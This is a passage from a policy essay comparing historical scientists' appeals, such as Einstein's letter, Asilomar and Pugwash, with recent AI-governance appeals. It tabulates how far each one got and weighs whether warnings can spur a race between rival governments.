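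Evidence on officials is scarcer. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected local officials in spring 2022 and a similar number a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The second survey came after the release of ChatGPT and the pause letter, and the researchers could not rule out other causes. These officials have no power over frontier AI, and none of these surveys shows whether an appeal influenced a decision by someone who does.

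### How far did each appeal get?

The table shows which of the six steps, from "received" to "conduct changed", each of the main appeals reached. A dash means there is no public evidence that the appeal reached that step.

| Appeal | Received | Answered | Meeting held | Channel set up | Channel used | Conduct changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | By Roosevelt | Favourably | Officials and physicists | Uranium committee | Yes | First government money |
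| Bohr's approach, 1944 | By both leaders | With a refusal | None with Stalin | – | – | – |
| Franck Report, 1945 | In Washington | Advisers disagreed | – | – | – | – |
| Szilard's petition, 1945 | Groves held it back | – | – | – | – | – |
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Sent to six leaders | – | Scientists only | Pugwash, unofficial | Regularly | Unproven |
| Pauling's petition, 1958 | By the UN | Senate inquiry | Test-ban talks, cause unclear | – | – | Perhaps, in 1963 |
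| Szilard's hotline idea, 1960 | By Khrushchev | Favourably | Negotiators | Hotline, 1963 | From 1967 | Partly, in crises |
| CFC warning, 1974 | By makers and governments | DuPont's conditional promise | Treaty talks | Yearly reporting | Yes | Yes, after ozone loss |
| Berg's letter, 1974 | By biologists | Favourably | Asilomar, 1975 | NIH oversight | Yes | Experiments deferred |
| Marshall's plan for reactor operators, 1989 | By operators | They joined | Moscow, 1989 | WANO | Reports and reviews | Probably |
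| Gene-editing appeal, 2015 | By researchers | Academies took it up | Washington, 2015 | – | – | Not by He |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Widely | In public | – | – | – | – |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Widely | Von der Leyen quoted it | – | – | – | – |
| IDAIS statements, 2023–2026 | By Chinese officials | With "enthusiasm" | In China | Similar one promised | – | Unproven |
| Red Lines call, 2025 | By diplomats | Without commitments | Workshops | – | – | – |
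| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Widely | No leading power agreed | – | – | – | – |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | By companies | Two endorsed it | – | – | – | – |
| Amodei's first essay, 2026 | By rivals | Altman agreed | – | Evaluators inside companies | With limited access | Partly, at OpenAI |
| Stubb and Støre's call, 2026 | By governments | Washington objected | Paris, separately | – | – | – |

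Einstein's and Berg's appeals changed conduct the fastest, and neither needed the consent of a rival government. Among the AI appeals, Amodei's had the clearest effect, because Altman made a matching promise about evaluators within hours. OpenAI had other reasons to look careful that month, but it probably wouldn't have chosen that measure on that day without Amodei's essay.

### Why do some appeals get further?

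Access to the leader helps, as the contrast between Einstein's letter and Szilard's petition shows. But Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill, and his appeal still failed. Access gets an appeal heard, and in a centralised state the leader's agreement may be enough, but a US president who is persuaded can still face a hostile Congress or a divided cabinet.

A specific request seems to help once somebody already wants to act, because it gives officials something to carry out. Historians can also recognise it later, as with the sealed seismic stations that Pugwash scientists suggested and Khrushchev offered to accept. The pause letter was also specific, stating a duration and naming a model, but nobody paused.

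Several successes, including the hotline and the cuts in CFCs, came soon after a scare. A scare holds leaders' attention only for a time, so an organiser with a proposal ready has an advantage over one who starts drafting afterwards. Berg's group acted without an accident to prompt it, but it also gave up little.

The explanation that best fits the agreements between rivals is that both sides wanted the result. This becomes circular if the only evidence that both wanted an agreement is that they signed one. For the 1963 test ban there is other evidence, because Moscow and Washington had each proposed limits on testing years before. In AI, both governments say they want to avoid misunderstandings, but only the American president has rejected global controls so openly, and neither government has offered to slow down.

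A first step that requires little of governments makes agreement easier and can build the habit of contact. It also reveals little about their intentions, because a government that plans to race would accept it too. It is hard to tell whether rivals agreed because the step required little or because they shared an interest, since they are more likely to want the same thing when it requires little of them.

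We can't tell from the table how much each condition contributes. Five conditions that are either present or absent make 32 possible combinations, but the table has only 19 cases, and they were not chosen at random.

### Can an appeal do harm?

Some critics think appeals replace action. A scientist can sign in a minute and feel that the job is done, and a head of government can endorse a principle instead of passing a law. Critics of the extinction warnings add that they feed hype and draw attention away from present harms. The best reply is that most signatories have no stronger way to influence policy, so signing replaces very little. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are also evidence that the warnings don't distract individual readers, though they can't show whether warnings shift research money or parliamentary time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)*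 explains the hype more simply, saying that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the warnings followed. The objection that appeals replace action is stronger against executives and ministers, who can change their own conduct on the day they sign, as Berg's group did.

The charge that warnings speed up a race has a precedent in 1939, when fear of a German bomb helped start the American bomb program. A warning that AI could take control also implies that AI could be extremely powerful. In the earlier race example, an appeal that raised a leader's estimate of the chance of losing control from 10% to 30% would cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, below the 3 from pacing together. But if the leader also concludes from the appeal that winning is worth 9 instead of 5, while losing control is still worth −5, racing alone is worth 4.8 (0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 5), more than before the appeal.

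Defenders can reply that Einstein asked for a weapons programme, while most AI appeals ask for restraint. They can add that Roosevelt knew little about uranium before Sachs visited him, whereas a president today can already see that AI is valuable because companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. This reply is convincing for general warnings, but less so for news from inside the laboratories. When more than a thousand staff write that their employers believe they may be close to automating AI research, a rival government learns how soon that might happen. Organisers can reduce the danger of encouraging a race by explaining why the winner might not be able to control the AI it built.

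Trump makes a version of the last objection when he argues, as the Los Angeles Times reports, that slowing down would give China an advantage. Opponents of talks fear that a rival will use them to collect information or gain time. They have a real example in the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, when the Soviet Union prepared a large series of tests while negotiations continued, then resumed testing at short notice.

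Talking doesn't in itself reduce a country's lead in AI. American companies kept training models while officials met in Geneva in 2024, and they could do the same during any later talks. A country loses ground only if it slows down while its rival does not, and the loss depends on how long that lasts. A country six months ahead could pause for six weeks to test its rival's sincerity and still have a lead of about four and a half months if the rival carried on. If the rival carried on during a year-long pause, the country would lose its whole lead, so it would need a way to check early on whether the rival had stopped too.
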